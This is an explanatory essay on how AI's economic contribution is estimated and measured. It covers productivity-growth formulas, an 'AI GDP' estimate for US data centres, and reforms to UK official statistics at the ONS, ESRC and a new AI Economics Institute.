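### The long-run estimates

Bontadini and colleagues also calculate what AI might add to productivity growth in the long run. In simplified form:

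AI's contribution = (n × a) + (n ÷ labour's share of income) × a

Here n is the knowledge-producing sector's share of the economy, and a is the extra TFP growth that AI gives that sector, in percentage points a year. The second term accounts for other firms using more knowledge as it becomes cheaper.

They set n at 15 per cent for the United States, a little below intangible investment's current share of business output, because AI may make intangibles cheaper to produce. They set a at 2.5 points and labour's share at 60 per cent. The formula gives 0.375 plus 0.625, or 1 percentage point a year. For Europe, with n at 10 per cent and a at 1 point, it gives about 0.3. The European figures are lower because the sector is smaller and has a weaker record. In 2015–2019 software added about 0.5 points a year to productivity growth in the United States, compared with about 0.2 in ten EU countries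 and 0.3 in Britain.

The estimate depends almost entirely on *a*. TFP in American software industries grew 2.1 points a year faster than in business as a whole before 2017, and 4.7 points faster afterwards. Bontadini and colleagues attribute the whole increase of 2.6 points to generative AI. They then assume that producers of all other intangibles, such as brands and product designs, will gain about as much as software producers did. If only a sector the size of software gained, with *n* at 5 per cent, the American figure would be 0.33 points.

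The estimates may also be too low, because they leave out spillovers between firms and any scientific breakthroughs that AI makes possible, and their data end in 2024. The formula also does not show when the gain would arrive. Bontadini and colleagues expected AI to largely avoid the early dip of the productivity J-curve, since it runs on computers and internet connections that firms already have. By April 2026 they were less sure, and thought firms might not yet have invested enough in reorganising their work. Other forecasts they cite for the next decade range from 0.12 to 3.5 points a year, so 1 point is optimistic but not extreme.

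### An economy of machines

Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia who also works at the AI company Anthropic's research institute, and Patrick McKelvey of the Bank of Canada use a different method in *Measuring the AI Economy* (2026). They imagine that all American data centres and AI laboratories are on an island that trades with the human economy. The island sells AI services, invests in new models, and imports electricity, labour and chips. Its "AI GDP" is what it produces minus what it imports. New chips add nothing to this figure in the year they arrive, for the same reason as the insurer's servers.

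The estimate of AI GDP starts with the electricity that AI data centres use, which is used to calculate how many hours each type of chip must have run. Multiplying those hours by each chip's rental price gives $219 billion of computing in 2025. The estimate assumes that half went on training and research and half on running models for users, and that services sold for 1.5 times the cost of the computing behind them. Subtracting the cost of power and labour leaves AI GDP of $251 billion, about the revenue of America's scheduled passenger airlines. The figure for 2023 was $42 billion.

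AI GDP grew by about 145 per cent a year in money terms, and by about 2,600 per cent after adjusting for quality. To make this adjustment, Korinek and McKelvey tracked the cheapest model that could reach a given level of performance. The price per token at each level fell by about 97 per cent a year. They reduced this to 94 per cent because models were also giving longer answers, so a dollar buys roughly 16 times as much as it did a year earlier. Spending on running models grew about 2.4-fold a year, so quality-adjusted output from running them grew about 39-fold. Training improved more slowly, so output from running and training combined grew by about 2,300 per cent a year. AI GDP grew faster still because the imports subtracted from it, such as electricity, grew more slowly.

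AI GDP in 2025 would be $31 trillion at 2023 prices, about as much as the American economy produces in a year. Nobody would have bought that much AI at those prices, so the figure doesn't measure AI's economic importance. Korinek and McKelvey themselves warn that the link between test performance and economic value is uncertain.

Their 94 per cent is far above the 38.5 per cent in *Is Software Eating the World?*, mainly because the two indices track different buyers. If a firm only needs a model good enough to sort its email, it can switch to a cheaper one every few months, and its costs fall steeply. A firm that always buys the best model gets a better product each year, but at a price that falls much more slowly. To build an official index, statisticians would need to know how much each kind of buyer spends.

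Even a perfect index would change GDP less than one might expect from these numbers. If statisticians decided that AI companies' real output had risen 39-fold, they would also have to raise the real inputs of the banks and insurers that bought it, which they subtract from those firms' output when calculating GDP. Measured productivity growth would move from the buyers of AI to its sellers. GDP would change only where AI goes to households, to foreign customers or into investment. Bontadini and colleagues note that American statisticians introduced a quality-adjusted price for cloud services in 2023, which changed the figures for individual industries but not GDP. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that better AI could have added at most 2 percentage points to American growth in 2024 and 4 in 2025, if every improvement had fed straight through to final goods. They do not claim that mismeasurement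 is large enough to matter to the headline figures today, but they expect it to matter more if AI starts to replace labour instead of assisting it.

The two main results are compatible, because software can account for half of measured productivity growth while most of the improvement in AI goes unmeasured. But Korinek and McKelvey write that productivity statistics have barely ticked up, whereas Bontadini and colleagues see annual growth rising from 0.8 to 2 per cent and suspect AI. AI GDP was $42 billion in 2023, less than 0.2 per cent of American GDP, and was presumably smaller before. Because the sector is so small and official figures leave out most of its gains in quality, it is unlikely to explain most of an improvement averaged over the years since 2017. Older machine learning, such as that used in search engines and online advertising, may explain some of it, but neither team has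 measured how much.

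## What has Westlake done about official statistics?

Since 2020 Westlake has led two organisations that depend on good public data. In both he has pressed for better data and easier access to it, but there is little sign that he used either job to campaign for a wider definition of investment in GDP.

### At the Royal Statistical Society

Westlake became chief executive of the Royal Statistical Society in July 2020, a few months into the pandemic, and much of what the Society then told government and Parliament about official statistics concerned Covid. He was responsible for its Covid-19 Task Force, according to UKRI's *New ESRC Executive Chair announced*. But according to the Society's *Our work on Covid-19*, the statisticians Sylvia Richardson and David Spiegelhalter headed the group, so its positions were not simply his.

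In December 2020 the Royal Statistical Society (2020) told two committees of MPs that the epidemic was "a crisis of data collection and analysis". The following March the Society (2021) published ten recommendations, including a full review of health statistics, real-time surveillance of infections and common statistical standards for tests. A year into the pandemic, nobody knew even how many people lived in England's care homes, and no data supported the claim that all of them had received a vaccine. The Society also complained that politicians too often cherry-picked data to persuade people.

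Commenting on the recommendations, Westlake called more generally for a "culture change", with more openness about evidence, stronger ways to challenge the misuse of statistics, and leaders with statistical skills.

A profile of Westlake from Cambridge University's Centre for Science and Policy, where he was a policy fellow, also lists the Society's Data Manifesto among the work he led. He took over an existing document, which the Society first issued in 2014 and updated in 2016 and 2019, according to its *RSS publishes its new Data Manifesto*. The ten recommendations, listed in the Society's *Our asks of government*, include adequate resources for the ONS, more data sharing between departments and more detailed figures in place of averages. The recommendation closest to Westlake's books asks Britain to keep pace with leading scientific nations on R&D, but it concerns spending on research,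 not how statisticians record that spending. Neither the manifesto's recommendations nor the March 2021 announcement on Covid mentions intangible investment or the asset boundary.

### Better data for research on growth

The ESRC funds research and the data researchers use, so Westlake's move there in 2023 gave him more direct influence. In *Promoting economic growth*, a 2025 post on his blog, he announced that growth would be one of the council's two thematic priorities. Growth was not among the five areas of focus in its previous plan.

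Part of Westlake's plan is to improve British microdata, which are records of individual people or firms. He writes that when he talks to researchers interested in growth, they soon mention how hard these data are to work with. He has heard many anecdotes of researchers, especially early in their careers, who would like to study Britain's economic problems but reluctantly choose other countries because the data are better. He gives no figures for how often this happens, but the incentive is plausible because a young economist needs publishable results within a few years and may not be able to wait for access to a British dataset.

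The ESRC's main response is a new investment in Administrative Data Research UK, which brings together government datasets and opens them to researchers. Westlake says the money will have a renewed focus on growth. He names two datasets, one on benefits and incomes across the UK and a linked employer–employee dataset, which joins workers' records to those of the firms that employ them. He notes that many other countries already have linked employer–employee data, but Britain does not yet.

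The ONS is building one. McKeown and Ayoubkhani (2026), in *Building a clearer picture of the labour market*, expected experimental results before the end of 2026, covering hiring, departures and moves between jobs. They also see it as a way to study how workers' outcomes relate to firms' performance and productivity.

Westlake's post does not connect the dataset to intangibles or AI, but one can infer that firm-level records could show how such investment is distributed among firms, which an industry total cannot. Suppose ten insurers each spend £10 million on software and AI one year, and the industry's total rises from £100 million to £150 million the next. Every insurer may have raised its spending to £15 million, which would mean AI is spreading through the industry. But the total would be the same if one insurer had raised its spending to £60 million while the other nine stayed at £10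 million. That firm would be pulling away from the rest, as Westlake and Haskel argue the best firms have done.

Workers' records could also help with the disagreement over why TFP growth slowed, because people take know-how with them when they change jobs. Westlake thinks firms invested less in intangibles and so left less for others to copy, while Haskel and his co-authors suspect that ideas now spread less easily. If firms gained much less in 2015 than in 2005 from each worker they hired from a firm that invested heavily in intangibles, that would favour Haskel's explanation. If the gain from each hire held steady but there were fewer heavy investors to hire from, that would favour Westlake's.

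The linked dataset could not do this alone, because payroll records don't show how staff divide their time or what their employer pays for AI. Researchers would need to add surveys of firms' spending. They would also have to account for how well firms are run, because well-run firms tend both to invest more and to perform better, so a simple comparison would exaggerate what the investment achieved.

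Westlake himself could use evidence on how R&D spending affects productivity. In *We are a vital part of a nutritious breakfast*, Coe (2026) asked him why British R&D spending had risen for a decade while productivity stagnated. Westlake replied that he had no strong research-based answer. His intuition was that things would have been worse without the spending, and that planning rules, land use and access to finance had limited what firms could do with the research.

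### The ONS after the Devereux review

The ONS would have to make any change to the national accounts, and it has spent the past few years repairing more basic figures. Its Labour Force Survey asks households about their work, but so few replied that the sample fell to about 14,000 households in Great Britain. McKeown and Ayoubkhani compared the survey with tax records to find which kinds of people were missing. Correcting for this would raise the estimated employment rate for early 2024 by 0.8 percentage points, though they describe the method as a proof of concept.

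In June 2025 the government published a review of the ONS's performance and culture by Sir Robert Devereux, a former senior civil servant (Devereux 2025, *Independent Review by Sir Robert Devereux KCB, June 2025*). He recommended separating the role of National Statistician, the government's principal adviser on statistics, from the job of running the ONS. The UK Statistics Authority, which oversees the ONS, and the Cabinet Office agreed, according to Civil Service World's *Devereux review highlights ‘deep seated issues’ at ONS*.

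The ONS published its own recovery plan for economic statistics, *Restoring Confidence, Improving Quality* (2025), the same day. It admitted that it had sometimes "tried to be all things to all people", which limited investment in core statistics, and planned to put a further £10 million, including around 150 skilled staff, into core economic and population figures. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *ONS response and maintaining progress* identifies an overhaul of the Labour Force Survey and a new register of businesses as the plan's two cornerstones. Research Live's *Operational and governance reforms needed at ONS, says review* explains that the ONS draws its samples of firms from such a register, so better coverage should make business surveys more representative. That would also improve surveys of intangible spending.

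The ONS has also narrowed its work. The UK Statistics Authority's *April 2025 to March 2026 plan* prioritised statistics on prices, GDP, employment and population. The ONS later decided to cut its output by 10 per cent and consolidate its business surveys, according to Civil Service World's *ONS to narrow focus and reduce output by 10%*. By June 2026 the ONS had completed 65 of 93 planned milestones for economic statistics and surveys, according to Beyond the Vote (2026).

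MPs were still severely critical of the ONS that autumn. UK Parliament's *ONS on path to improve reputation but must learn from past failures* (2026) summarises a report in which a committee of MPs blamed a toxic culture at senior levels of the ONS and criticised the Authority's board and the Cabinet Office for failing to act. But the committee welcomed the efforts at reform.

Three days before that report, the government named André Loranger, then Canada's Chief Statistician, as National Statistician for a five-year term. He had earlier been responsible for Canada's economic statistics, including GDP, according to the UK government's *André Loranger appointed as new United Kingdom National Statistician*. That experience would be useful in a debate about the asset boundary, but he has not promised one. In his first week, Loranger (2026) wrote in *Listening, learning and looking to the future*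 that he was starting by asking what users need and where the system could work better. He did not mention intangibles.

On 20 November the UK Statistics Authority accepted the MPs' findings, and both the Authority and the government promised to revisit the ONS's leadership structure in the coming months, according to UK Parliament's *UK Statistics Authority accepts Committee findings in full* (2026). They have not yet decided whether to keep the two top jobs separate permanently.

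### A separate institute for AI

In June 2026, the UK government launched the AI Economics Institute to study AI's economic effects. The institute is a joint body of the Treasury and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and it does not set policy. Its chair is Simon Johnson, a Nobel Prize-winning economist and former chief economist of the IMF. The government says in *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026) that the institute will develop data, "measurement frameworks" and scenarios for AI's effects on productivity, jobs and growth.

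The Institute may obtain information that the ONS lacks. More than 20 large companies, including BT and EDF, have agreed to share data on how they use AI at work. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have promised to share insights about how AI is used across the British economy. Their joint statement does not mention sales to each industry, which statisticians would need to work out how much firms spend on AI services.

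The Institute will also explore with the ONS and the tax authority, HMRC, which of their datasets researchers could use. In October the Treasury announced £10 million a year for research into how AI will reshape jobs and industry (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

### Wider measures or better surveys first?

A 2026 correction to the productivity figures gives the best reason to repair basic surveys first. The ONS used to calculate output per hour from the hours people reported in the Labour Force Survey. Taylor (2026), in *Introducing our improved measure of productivity*, explains that this increasingly overstated hours worked and so understated productivity growth. A new method that combines several sources raised the estimate of average growth in output per hour between 2009 and 2019 from 0.7 to 1.3 per cent a year, or from about 7 to 14 per cent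 over the decade.

The change of 0.6 percentage points a year is larger than the usual effect of adding all the uncounted intangibles, which Bontadini and colleagues put at a few tenths of a point at most. It also affects arguments about the British slowdown, including Westlake's 2025 post, in which he wrote that productivity had "scarcely increased since 2007". Taylor still finds a significant slowdown after the financial crisis, but a smaller one than the old figures showed.

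Lowering the growth of hours by 0.6 points would also raise TFP growth, by 0.36 points if labour earns 60 per cent of income (0.6 × 0.6). Bontadini and colleagues estimate that British TFP growth was −0.22 points a year in 2008–2019. If their data overstated hours growth by the same 0.6 points, correcting the error would make that figure positive, and mismeasured hours would explain some of the apparent weakness in innovation.

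Estimates of own-account investment start from staff numbers and pay, so errors in employment and earnings figures carry over into the wider accounts. A new measure based on unreliable surveys could make the accounts look more precise without making them so.

Many users of official statistics want the existing ones fixed first. In a letter to Loranger, the Royal Statistical Society (2026), now under a different chief executive, supported an initial focus on bringing economic statistics up to standard. The CfM-NIESR survey *The Quality and Usefulness of ONS Statistics* asked 18 economists which improvement would do most for economic policy. Three-fifths chose labour market statistics, while the digital economy and the national accounts each got about a tenth of the votes, or roughly two.

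But those who want wider measures have a good reason not to wait. Better data on hours show how fast productivity grew, but not what firms did to raise it. Firms are retraining staff and reorganising work around AI now, and most will not be able to say in 2030 how their employees divided their time in 2026. If nobody asks them soon, economists studying AI's early years will have to rely on assumed time shares, as Corrado and colleagues did for earlier decades.

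Some improvements to the statistics would help with both problems. Jonathon Hazell of the London School of Economics, a member of the CfM-NIESR panel, said timely productivity figures for each industry were essential for seeing which industries benefit from AI. He thought the existing industry accounts were revised too heavily to support firm conclusions. The ONS plans to publish industry figures using the new method in spring 2027.

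The case for putting most of the ONS's staff and money into repairing the core surveys first is stronger, because their errors have already proved large and they feed into almost every other economic estimate. But the ONS could still add a few questions about AI spending and training to business surveys while it redesigns them. The ESRC or the AI Economics Institute could pay for that work, and the ONS could publish the results outside headline GDP, as it has done with its wider estimates of intangibles.
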